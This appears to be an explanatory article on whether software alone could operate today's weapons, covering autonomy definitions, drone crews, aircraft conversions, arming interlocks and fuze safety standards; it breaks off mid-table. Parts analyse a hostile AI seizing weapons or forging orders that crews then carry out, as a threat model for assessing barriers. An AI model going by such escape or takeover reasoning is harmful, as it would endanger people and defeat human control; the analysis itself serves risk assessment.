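# Why most weapons cannot be operated by a computer alone, and the safeguards that require human approval

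## What it means for a computer to operate a weapon

A weapon system is a weapon together with the platform, sensors, software and people needed to use it. Armed forces began using computers in the twentieth century, first to calculate where a gun should point and later to steer missiles and track aircraft. In the 2020s some drones began to carry software that picks out targets. Armed forces have kept rules and devices that stop a weapon from firing until a person with the proper authority approves.

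How much a computer could do with a weapon without human help matters in two debates. Governments disagree over weapons built to act alone, and people who study the risks of advanced AI disagree over whether a hostile AI system could seize existing weapons. A common reply to the second concern is that most existing weapons need people to move, load, arm, aim, approve and fire them, so software that gained access to their computers could not use them unaided. Checking this claim for each weapon first requires defining what "operating" a weapon involves.

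### The functions in order

Five weapons illustrate a range of cases. A towed howitzer is a heavy gun that a truck pulls into place and a crew loads and fires by hand. In a crewed fighter aircraft, computers help move the control surfaces, while a pilot decides where to fly and when to release a weapon. A Patriot battery, an American air-defence unit, links a radar and a control station to missile launchers, and its computers can run much of an engagement (the use of a weapon against a particular target) while the crew watches. A small strike drone carries a camera and a warhead, and an operator guides it to its target. A land-based nuclear missile, such as the American Minuteman III, stands ready in a silo until a crew in an underground control centre launches it on the president's order.

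The use of any of these weapons consists of eight functions. Suppose a howitzer crew answers a request for fire on parked enemy trucks, and a soldier elsewhere attacks a single truck with a strike drone.

| Function | Towed howitzer | Small strike drone |
|---|---|---|
| Move and supply: bring the weapon into range with fuel, power and ammunition | A driver tows the gun; soldiers set it up and carry shells to it | Soldiers carry the drone forward; after launch its autopilot flies it where the operator directs |
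| Load: put the munition where the weapon can launch it | Crew members lift a shell of about 45 kg, ram it into the barrel and add propellant | Soldiers set up the launch tube; the warhead already sits inside the drone |
| Detect and identify: find an object and establish what it is | A forward observer sees the trucks and reports their position | The drone's camera sends video, and the operator recognises a truck, sometimes with help from software |
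| Decide: choose the object as a target and choose a weapon for it | Soldiers in a fire direction centre assign the gun; a computer there calculates the aim | The operator marks the truck on a screen |
| Approve: permit the attack | An officer with engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, gives permission | The operator or a commander with that authority gives permission |
| Arm: change the munition from a state in which it cannot detonate as designed to one in which it can | A crew member sets the fuze; a mechanism inside it arms the shell after firing | Electronics on board arm the warhead once the operator commits to the attack |
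| Fire: launch the munition or send it into the target | A crew member pulls a cord | Guidance software steers the final dive, and the fuze sets off the warhead |
| Assess: look at the result and judge whether to attack again | The observer watches where the shells land and sends corrections | Another drone or an observer looks, because the first drone has destroyed itself |

Armies differ in the details, but this division of labour is typical. Both missions use computers. The howitzer unit's computer uses the trucks' position, the weather and the type of shell to calculate a bearing and an angle for the barrel. Soldiers then have to act on those numbers. A false result could send shells to the wrong place, but the gun would not fire unless someone loaded it.

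The drone's operator, by contrast, contributes judgement after launch but no physical effort. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone of this kind, and gave up control only at the final dive. Its guidance software could keep pursuing a target the operator had picked even after the data link failed.

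Software can also take over one function from a person while the rest of the mission stays the same. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a *New York Times* investigation into the strike. According to that investigation, people directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then selected the particular object to hit, probably some propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from a small Nvidia computer and apparent image-recognition software in the wreckage. If they are right, people still moved, loaded and launched the drone and chose the place, but not the specific object to hit.

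Crews can perform some of the eight functions long before a weapon is fired. They placed the Minuteman missiles in their silos long ago, and a Patriot crew on alert has already loaded its launchers. The relevant number is how many functions remain when a weapon is in the state its crew normally keeps it in. An idle howitzer is usually unloaded, so nearly all of the functions remain.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous systems

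When a fighter pilot fires a homing missile, the missile's seeker senses the target and a computer moves the fins to keep the missile on course. The computer does this alone, making corrections far faster than a person could. But it depends on the ground crew who hung the missile on the aircraft and the pilot who flew within range, chose the target and fired. Similarly, no human controls a bullet once someone has pulled the trigger, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The person who pulled the trigger still operated the gun.

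The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes weapon systems mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

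Software in a semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, but the operator must decide which targets to engage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is. A machine that attacks whatever matches a stored profile is therefore autonomous, even if it is much simpler than a missile classed as semi-autonomous.

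The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not sharp, because a weapon's category can depend partly on how crews use it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is guiding them. The U.S. Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded area, the missile would come closer to selecting its own target.

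Groups of targets cause another difficulty. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "tanks of this model" is too broad to count as a specific target group. Just Security describes a case between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt down the tanks one by one, since a person selected the formation but no person has looked at the vehicles the drones now find.

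Public debate more often describes weapons by whether a human is in, on, or out of the loop. A system with a human in the loop attacks only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous systems, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The match is rough, and Outlook India notes that states have not agreed on these phrases as legal categories.

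These terms also don't always describe how soldiers use a weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but it shows that the same weapon can be described both ways.

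A newer text may have replaced the directive's 2023 definitions. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that.

A broader criticism is that the directive's categories fit individual weapons better than the networks that now connect them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If an army adopted such software, a computer could choose targets for every howitzer while soldiers still loaded each gun by hand. The claim that existing howitzers need people would still hold, but those people would be carrying out the computer's choices, and their presence would protect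 anyone only if they were able and willing to refuse.

### Designed autonomy and unauthorised control

Whether engineers built a weapon to act without an operator is a question of designed autonomy. It is often confused with the question of unauthorised control, which is whether software that nobody authorised could make the weapon act.

A weapon's autonomy does not determine whether an outsider could take control of it. A Patriot battery has a good deal of designed autonomy, but that alone does not show that an outsider could get into its computers. A remotely piloted drone may have no autonomy as the U.S. Department of Defense directive defines it, because a person picks every target. But that person's commands arrive as data, so unauthorised control is a serious concern for the drone in a way that it is not for a gun fired by a hand-pulled cord. The directive also distinguishes unintended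 engagements from unauthorised control. It requires safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

Just Security reports that certain weapons could already operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Those limits may be enough for a debate about military policy, since soldiers generally follow their procedures. They protect much less against unauthorised software, because a procedure that requires an operator's consent restrains a program only if engineers have built the requirement into the machine.

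Formal US policy on designed autonomy began in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* reported the first version of the directive, dated 21 November of that year, which defined an autonomous weapon in almost the same way as the 2023 version. The directive's guidelines were meant mainly to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and they listed enemy cyberattack as a possible cause. International talks began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the US government does not support. According to Outlook India, states did not agree on the basic elements of a definition until September 2026.

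The argument about unauthorised control has a different history and appeared early in fiction. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a computer tries to launch America's nuclear missiles, and it gets close because the Air Force has replaced the launch crews with machines. Writers on AI risk later raised the possibility seriously, as one way an AI system with its own goals might do great harm. Sceptics reply that such a system could use few weapons, because human crews still operate most of them.

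Evidence about how much autonomy people give weapons does not settle whether a hostile program could take them over. Neither a drone designed to attack on its own nor a policy of keeping a human in the loop shows whether such a program could take over a fighter wing.

### Making the claim testable

The claim that most existing weapons need people can't be tested until its terms are defined. "Most" could refer to the number of weapons or to the harm they do, and the two measures can give different results. Rifles, mortars and towed guns vastly outnumber strike drones, yet drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate that Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Nuclear missiles are few, but a handful of them could kill more people than all the howitzers in a large army. "Most" naturally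 refers to the number of weapons in service, but harm needs a separate count because the weapons that don't need people could be the ones that do the most damage.

Any claim about "existing" weapons needs a date, because armed forces are trying to field more autonomous ones. In October 2026 the US Army's acting secretary ordered the service to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo under which a planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. The command would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A sensible cut-off is the end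 of 2026, and "existing" should cover only weapons in operational use, not prototypes or test models.

"Unaided" means that no person performs any of the remaining functions, knowingly or not. If software forged an order that led a crew to load and fire a howitzer, the software would have had human help. This would be consistent with the claim that most weapons cannot be operated by a computer alone, but the shells would be just as dangerous to the people being fired on.

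Someone assessing a particular weapon can start with the physical facts: whether a computer can move the controls or they need hands, what has to happen before the munition arms and the weapon fires, and whether the weapon could then find and attack a target by itself. These facts rule out a howitzer almost immediately as a weapon that software could use unaided, so there is no need to study its data links. If the physical facts don't rule a weapon out, the next check is whether an intruder on a network could reach the functions that matter.

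The next checks cover the human safeguards, starting with who must approve an attack with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons need a separate check because their safeguards are much stricter. Approval protects people only if those who give it have the time, the information and the freedom to refuse, so the quality of the approval needs checking too. The last check is for deception, which applies to all five weapons, including the howitzer, because a crew can do every part of its job correctly while following a false order.

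## Checking whether a computer can move the controls

A computer can move a weapon's controls only if the weapon has an actuator (a motor, valve or switch that turns signals into movement) and a data connection between the computer and the actuator. Many weapons in service lack one or the other. An assessor can usually check for both by examining the hardware and its manuals. Missing hardware is also a more reliable barrier than a rule or a password, because a program cannot install it.

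### Controls that need hands

Soldiers aim the M777, an American towed howitzer, by turning handwheels that swing and raise the barrel. An electronic display on the gun shows them the bearing and angle they need, but nothing connects the display to the wheels. The crew also has to load the gun by hand for every shot.

Other artillery has more machinery. Archer, a Swedish gun on a truck chassis, carries 21 rounds in a magazine and loads them automatically, so its three or four crew members can fire without leaving the cab. On a gun like this, computer-controlled machinery already moves the barrel and the shells, and the next manual job is refilling the magazine. The assessor therefore has to check the particular model rather than artillery as a whole.

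Some machines have powerful actuators that a computer can barely influence. In a standard Black Hawk, the US Army's main transport helicopter, the pilot's stick and pedals move rods and hydraulic valves that change the angle of the rotor blades. Its electronics can make only limited corrections. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure how the pilot moves the stick, and a computer sends electrical signals to the actuators. The F-16 fighter has had fly-by-wire controls since it entered service in the late 1970s. Its computer can move the control surfaces, but the pilot still works the throttle, the landing gear and many cockpit switches by hand.

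A Patriot battery requires much less manual work during an engagement. Three soldiers in its control station send commands to the launchers electronically. Most of the battery's roughly 90 soldiers do physical work that can't be done by sending a signal. They drive and position the vehicles, keep the generators running, repair the radar and use a crane to load new missiles onto the launchers.

The table compares only the physical obstacles for the five example weapons. Later checks cover the safeguards. Crew sizes are approximate and vary between armies.

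| Weapon | People who operate it | Work that needs hands | How far it could get without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed howitzer | Eight to ten in a full gun crew | Towing, aiming, loading and firing | An idle gun could not fire once |
| Crewed fighter | One or two aircrew, plus a ground crew | Fuelling, hanging weapons, starting up, working cockpit controls | An unconverted jet would stay on the ground |
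| Patriot battery | Three in the control station, about 90 in the whole battery | Moving, refuelling, reloading and repairing | It could use the missiles already on its launchers while its generators had fuel |
| Small strike drone | A small team for each strike | Preparing the warhead and launching | One attack, once somebody had launched it |
| Land-based nuclear missile | Two officers in the control centre, plus maintenance and security teams | Turning launch switches and maintaining the missile | The missile needs no loading, but the launch switches need hands |

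Fuel, ammunition and repairs limit even the weapons that a computer could move. A fighter typically needs several hours of skilled maintenance for each hour of flight, though the figure depends on the model and on which jobs the air force counts. It also lands within a few hours needing fuel and, if it has attacked anything, more weapons. If software took over a fighter wing and the ground crews refused to work, the aircraft would stop flying within days.

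The need for people to resupply and repair weapons protects against a long campaign much better than against a single attack. A strike drone never needs a second battery or a repair, and Patriot launchers on alert are already loaded. For weapons like these, the assessor has to consider what the weapon could do with the fuel and ammunition it already has.

### The people behind an unmanned weapon

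Armed forces call a weapon "unmanned" when nobody is inside it, but people are usually still involved in using it. A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video from its camera. CSIS counts three to six people involved in hitting one target with one such drone. A strike often combines several aircraft, some to scout and others to attack, and each has its own pilot. Another person watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides on the attack.

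By that count, one drone strike can take more than half as many people as a full howitzer crew, which can fire several shells in a minute. CSIS presents the figure as typical of Ukrainian and Russian missions but does not break it down by unit or type of drone, so it is best treated as a rough guide. It is still enough to show that moving people out of a vehicle does not by itself remove them from operating the weapon.

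A computer faces a strong physical obstacle to operating a first-person-view drone before launch, but almost none afterwards. The team's engineer has to attach a warhead to an airframe, and somebody has to place the drone where it can take off. The pilot and the person watching the feeds work through screens and controllers, so their instructions already travel as data, and software could take over both jobs without any new motors.

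Armies also want to shrink these teams. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war. Each strike takes three to six people, so staffing limits how many drones an army can use at once. CSIS concludes that only software can remove this limit. If armies adopt it, the screen-based jobs are likely to disappear first, leaving mostly the people who prepare and launch the drones.

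### Systems that cannot exchange data

Motors and wiring are of little use if the computer sends commands in a format the equipment doesn't recognise. Many military systems have this problem, including systems in the same army.

In May 2026 the US Army gathered engineers at Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak, an attempt to get its missile systems, vehicles, drones and command software to exchange data. Some of this equipment is based on designs from the 1980s or earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026). For decades the Army had bought systems one by one without seriously requiring that they work together, and because it was the manufacturers' only customer, they had little reason to offer open connections. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that the government had created "a perverse incentive".

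In many command posts, soldiers gathered data by hand from eight or nine screens because the machines couldn't pass information to each other, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). Miller compared the arrangement to a house in which every appliance needs its own adapter, and said the soldiers had become the adapters. They were there to copy information between machines, not to serve as a safeguard.

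The engineers worked on application programming interfaces, or APIs, which are sets of rules that let one program request data or actions from another. About 600 people from more than 50 companies took part, and by the Army's count they opened the interfaces of over 70 military capabilities. Companies had to show how their systems communicate but could keep the inner workings secret. The engineers also worked on replacing decades-old message standards, according to MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First Jailbroken Defense Systems to CENTCOM*. Air defence against drones came first, and some of the newly connected systems had gone to the Middle East by the end of May.

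The figure of 70 capabilities is the Army's own count of opened interfaces. An interface may let a program read a radar's data without letting it command a launcher. The Army still planned to test and harden the new connections at laboratories in Alabama and Maryland. But one purpose of the work was to let new interceptors, the weapons that shoot down drones, communicate with radars they couldn't use before, which brings computers closer to the functions that matter in an attack.

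Supply data had similar gaps. Army business systems staff visited the operation and found that tactical units increasingly needed logistics and maintenance records, according to the U.S. Army's *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems*. With better data, a supply unit could see which launcher is short of missiles, though soldiers would still have to deliver them.

CSIS considers Operation Jailbreak a step in the right direction but "a patch on a fragmented architecture". It contrasts the American approach with Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. Delta's developers connected modern drones and sensors first and older systems later, which is much easier than rebuilding old equipment around new software. If CSIS is right, American weapons with old electronics will stay hard to connect for years. That difficulty helps protect them from computer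 control, but it is a side effect of how the Army bought them, and the Army is now paying engineers to remove it. An assessor should give it much less weight than a missing motor and should check whether it still exists.

### What engineers had to add to crewed machines

Engineers who convert a crewed machine to work without a crew have to add parts that do the crew's work. A list of those parts is therefore good evidence of what the original machine lacked.

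The largest recent programme turned retired F-16s into QF-16s, full-size targets at which American forces fire missiles. The F-16 already had fly-by-wire controls, but Boeing still had to add equipment to operate them in place of a pilot. A 2010 programme briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, lists throttle control, automatic take-off and landing, programmed manoeuvres and a link for remote commands. Boeing also installed explosive charges that destroy the aircraft if its controllers lose control of it, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Marks Final Delivery of Converted QF-16 Target Drone to USAF* (2025). The finished aircraft could fly like a fighter, but workers had usually removed its radar and cannon before the conversion began.

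Each QF-16 conversion took about six months and cost between $1 million and $2 million, according to *QF-16 Zombie Vipers To Keep Flying And Dying Into The 2030s* (Trevithick, 2025). According to AFCEA's *Boeing to Provide QF-16 Aerial Targets*, the Air Force paid $27.7 million for 23 aircraft with four-year warranties on the added equipment. That is about $1.2 million each, which is within Trevithick's range. Neither figure includes the value of the old jet.

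The first aircraft took far longer than six months. Boeing won its initial contract, worth about $70 million, in 2010. A QF-16 first flew with a pilot in 2012 and without one in 2013, according to Defense One's *Air Force expands QF-16 training to manned and unmanned missions* (2017), and the type entered service in 2016. Boeing inspected a converted aircraft in 2015 and found badly spliced and routed wiring, then found similar problems in the first three it had delivered, according to *QF-16 FSAT*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

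People remained involved throughout. Mechanics pulled each jet out of desert storage and rebuilt it, in as little as 18 days, according to Ferguson's *Target Acquired*. A test pilot then flew it before Boeing added the remote-control equipment. On uncrewed flights, controllers on the ground direct the aircraft, and mechanics service it between missions. Boeing delivered the 127th and last QF-16 in late 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Full-Scale Aerial Target* reports that the Air Force wants to keep up to 90 flying until at least 2035. Defense Daily's *Air Force Interested In New, Lower-Cost Aerial Targets* reports that in 2026 the Air Force was also looking for cheaper targets.

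The QF-16 follows commands and programmed routines, but software can choose the manoeuvres of the X-62A, a single modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In April 2026 an AI program flew the X-62A towards a live training jet, using data from an infrared sensor pod under the aircraft. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In these tests, which involved no weapons, an intercept meant steering into a tactical position near the other jet.

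Lockheed Martin says engineers integrated and ground-tested the AI programs on the X-62A in three months. Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* reports that the aircraft already had about 30 years of proven onboard safety protections, so three months is a poor guide to how long the work would take on an ordinary fighter. Developers still compare the software's behaviour with that of safety pilots, according to GPS Daily's *RTX radar selected to support autonomous X-62A fighter testing*. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Test Pilot School also tested rules that keep the software within limits set by its users. The aircraft is due to get a new radar, more computing power and modern network links next. None of these sources gives a price for the modifications.

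A second Air Force programme, VENOM, better shows the work involved in more ordinary F-16s. Engineers added hardware, software and instruments that let AI programs fly the aircraft. The modified jets began flying in June 2026, and an AI program first controlled one in July, with a pilot in the cockpit to monitor it, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). Ground tests and simulations had been under way since 2024. One test pilot credited years of design, modification and planning by a team of hundreds.

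Aircraft with mechanical controls need more work before a computer can fly them. To build the H-60Mx, an experimental Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot, Sikorsky gave a standard UH-60M fly-by-wire controls. It also added sensors around the airframe and a flight computer for its Matrix autonomy software, according to FlightGlobal's *Sikorsky delivers first autonomous-capable H-60Mx Black Hawk to US Army*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the helicopter with a $6 million grant in 2024. The Army and Sikorsky did the installation during 2025, according to Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army*.

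The grant paid for one helicopter, whose technology took more than a decade to develop, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). An earlier converted Black Hawk flew with nobody on board in 2022. The Army received the H-60Mx in March 2026 and began testing how well people could control it from the ground and how it performed on its own.

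People need less skill to direct such a helicopter. In a 2025 exercise, a National Guard soldier used a tablet to direct a converted Black Hawk carrying a 2,900-pound (1,300 kg) load slung underneath, according to Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026). The soldier took over part of the pilots' job, and the helicopter still needed people to fuel and maintain it.

A separate Army project is converting the older UH-60L to carry cargo. On 19 November 2026 the company Near Earth Autonomy flew its version, the RUC-60, through automatic take-offs and landings in Tennessee. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that operators on the ground directed the missions and sent holding commands from more than 45 nautical miles (83 km) away. The helicopter used a laser sensor to detect obstacles and checked rough landing sites for slopes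 and other hazards. The company plans more demonstration flights in 2027.

The US Army has also converted a weapon, the HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launcher, which normally has a crew of three. The standard HIMARS already aims its launcher with powered, computer-controlled machinery, so the converted version, called the Autonomous Multi-domain Launcher, mainly needed equipment for driving with nobody in the cab and for operating the launcher remotely. The Army fired practice rockets from a prototype in 2024. People still commanded the launches and had to supply new rockets. This conversion is more relevant to the concern about hostile software than the helicopters are, because it removed the crew from a machine built to attack.

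### The falling cost of conversion

If an air force can convert a fighter in six months for less than $2 million, the need for a person at the controls might seem temporary. A new fighter costs tens of millions of dollars, so the price of a conversion would hardly matter to a government that wanted uncrewed fighters. The US Air Force has been converting retired fighters into uncrewed targets since the late 1950s, starting with jets much older than the F-16.

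The low price applies to a favourable case, because the F-16 already had electronic flight controls, Boeing repeated the same design 127 times, and the converted aircraft only had to serve as targets. The $6 million for the H-60Mx isn't directly comparable, because it funded an experimental aircraft with far more capable software. Still, Sikorsky had to replace the existing controls with electronic ones, which an F-16 already has.

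Costs for mechanically controlled aircraft may fall too. The Army wants a standard autonomy kit that would fit all its hundreds of Black Hawks, and Sikorsky has already installed its Matrix system on three models. The Army has not published a price for the kit, and it was still testing the technology in 2026.

A towed howitzer would need far more than a kit. Engineers would have to add motors to aim the barrel, a mechanism to load it, a power supply and a way to move the gun without a truck driver. These changes would make it a different weapon, and an army that wanted one could buy a gun like Archer instead. For an army that wants automated weapons, replacing towed guns, mortars and rifles is more realistic than converting them.

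Most of the uncrewed aircraft in the news are also trials. The X-62A and the H-60Mx are single aircraft, and the RUC-60 is still flying demonstrations. In October 2026 Airbus and its partners completed the seventh test event for an uncrewed version of the UH-72 helicopter, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). Of these conversions, only the QF-16 reached a large fleet, and deliveries took nearly eleven years, or about one aircraft a month. At that rate, converting 500 Black Hawks would take more than 40 years. A government in a hurry could go much faster, since the Air Force ordered only as many targets as it needed. It would still need hangars, parts, mechanics and test pilots.

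Software can't do this work itself. Mechanics have to open the aircraft, install actuators and wiring, and test the result, usually over months and under contracts that many people see. A program that depended on them would not be acting alone. Once they have finished, though, the physical obstacle is gone for anyone who later gains control of the aircraft's computers. An assessor who cleared a helicopter model in 2025 because its controls were mechanical would have to check whether the particular aircraft had since received a kit.

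## Checking what must happen before a weapon arms and fires

A computer that can move a weapon's controls may still be unable to set it off. Bombs, shells and missiles spend years in depots and travel by truck, ship and aircraft, so engineers protect the people nearby by building in interlocks, devices that block an action until a separate condition is met. The condition may be a person's hand on a switch, an electrical signal, or a physical event such as the jolt of launch. An assessor needs to know which conditions a weapon requires, because software can send an electrical signal but can't perform a physical step such as pulling out a pin.

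### From storage to detonation

A bomb carried by a fighter passes through most of these interlocks. Its fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, keeps the bomb safe during storage and handling, arms it after sensing the conditions of actual use, and fires it at the right moment, according to the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994). In many fuzes, a metal barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the main explosive, which is much harder to set off. If the detonator goes off by accident, the barrier stops the explosion from spreading. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a US military training presentation, defines such a fuze as armed once the barrier has moved too far to block such an explosion.

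Ground crew hang the bomb on a rack under the aircraft and fit safety pins, which hold parts of the rack or the weapon in a safe position. The pins usually carry red streamers so that nobody forgets them. The crew pull the pins out shortly before take-off and put them back after landing if any weapons remain. The U.S. Air Force's *36WGI91-102* (2025), a set of instructions for one of its wings, covers the procedure after landing. Before anyone makes the weapons safe, a member of the ground crew confirms by hand signals that the armament switches are off, and the aircrew keep their hands where the ground crew can see them.

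In the air, the next barrier is the master arm switch in the cockpit. On the T-45A, a US Navy training jet, the switch's SAFE position removes all power from the armament circuits, according to the training material *Other T-45A Systems*. Relays on the landing gear also cut power to the switch while the jet is on the ground. *Master Arm Control Panel Assembly*, from another Navy training manual, describes a panel on which SAFE prevents the crew from releasing or firing weapons, although they can still jettison them in an emergency. Moving the switch to ARM sends an input to the weapons computer and supplies the power needed for release.

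A computer can do most of the work between these steps. On two older Navy patrol aircraft, the P-3C and the S-3A, a computer helped run the release system in its normal automatic mode. *Automatic Mode* reports that the pilot still had final control through the master arm switch and a second power switch.

When the pilot presses the release button, the aircraft sends the weapon an electrical signal. Tonex, a training company, explains that many weapons have a separate "release consent" connection for this signal. The weapon accepts a hazardous command, such as an order to arm its warhead, only while the signal is present. The bomb rack also has an interlock. Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, a Department of Defense standard, a powered mechanism moves the interlock to its armed position on the aircraft's command. The interlock can return to safe if the crew no longer intend to release the bomb or if the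 rack loses power.

Once the bomb has left the aircraft, its fuze has to sense that it was released. The fuze then waits until the bomb is far enough away that an explosion would not endanger the aircraft. An impact, a timer or a sensor can set off the warhead only after this arming delay.

### The rule for fuzes

According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation by a US Army fuze engineer, most fuzes of the First World War and earlier relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. During the Second World War, designers began requiring two separate physical conditions before a fuze could arm. That principle is now part of MIL-STD-1316, the US safety standard for fuzes in conventional munitions.

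The standard requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming on its own. The two must respond to different physical conditions, which the standard calls environments. At least one must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move or after launch. A deliberate action by the crew can count as the other only if it irreversibly commits the munition to launch. Nobody should be able to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

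In an artillery shell, for example, one lock typically opens under the acceleration of firing and another under the spin from the barrel's grooves. Dropping a crate of shells jolts them but doesn't produce sustained spin. In the US Navy report *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, Fowler (1999) recommends relying on conditions that occur at no other time in a munition's life, and considers launch acceleration almost ideal. Bombs are harder to design for because falling from an aircraft produces fewer distinctive conditions than a rocket launch.

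The 1998 edition of the Department of Defense's standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, also limits how often the safety system may fail. Before somebody deliberately starts the arming sequence, it may fail in no more than one fuze in a million. While a shell is still in the barrel, no more than one in 10,000 may arm, and no more than one in a million may explode. Between the barrel and a safe distance, no more than one in 1,000 may arm early, and the risk of an explosion must be as low as practical. Redington lists the same figures in 2024.

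A failure rate of one in a million is hard to test for. To show it with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. Fowler gives this difference as a practical reason for requiring two features, since engineers can test each for a rate of one in 1,000 and multiply the results.

By Fowler's count, the Navy had put more than 175,000 devices of one family into service since 1957 without a safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, that record shows a failure rate below about one in 58,000. Showing a rate as low as one in a million still depends on analysis of the design.

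The edition in force is the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017), or MIL-STD-1316F, which replaced the 1998 edition. The department's notice of the same title (2023) confirmed that it was still valid, and a standards catalogue lists it as current. The 2017 edition added a section on electronic logic and a definition of common-cause failure, the failure of several parts for a single reason.

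### Why two safeguards can fail together

Suppose that each of a fuze's two safety features fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This just meets the limit for a fuze in storage. Now suppose that a fire, a manufacturing fault or some other shared cause disables both features once in 10,000 cases. The total chance of losing both becomes roughly

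1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 101/1,000,000.

Among a million fuzes, about 100 would lose both features through the shared cause and one through coincidence. The design would fail about 100 times as often as the standard allows, even though each feature would fail no more often than before.

Adding a third feature would hardly help if the same fire disabled it too. Coincidental failures would become a thousand times rarer, but the 100 failures in a million from the shared cause would remain. Making the shared cause ten times rarer would cut the total from 101 failures in a million to 11. Separating the features therefore improves safety much more than adding another.

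Complete separation isn't possible, as Fowler concedes. Two mechanical locks in the same housing both depend on that housing staying intact. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), by the chairman of the Army's fuze safety board, set out plans for the current edition that were meant to limit the problem in electronic fuzes. Designers would have to isolate the safety features from the munition's other functions, and the logic that controls arming could have no other function. Any software they couldn't isolate would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard.

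Software makes these calculations harder because the same bug is present in every copy, whereas a spring breaks at random. Redington reports that the Army's review board puts the failure probability of software at around 100% when it analyses a fuze. Engineers can then skip the details of the code if the other parts meet the limit without it. Under this assumption, a software lock and a mechanical lock that fails once in 1,000 cases have a combined failure rate of one in 1,000, far too high for a stored munition. Adding a second, independent mechanical lock with the same failure rate would lower this to one in a million.

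### Grading software by its control over a hazard

The US military uses MIL-STD-882E for hazards in the whole weapon system, which includes launchers and control stations as well as fuzes. The Department of Defense's 2012 text, *MIL-STD-882E*, added practices for software safety. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), made limited changes to that text. By 2024, a working group of the armed services was considering whether to revise the standard or replace some of it with civilian standards.

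The standard places each software function in one of five categories by how much control it has over a hazard. The examples in the table do not come from the standard.

| Category | What the software can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
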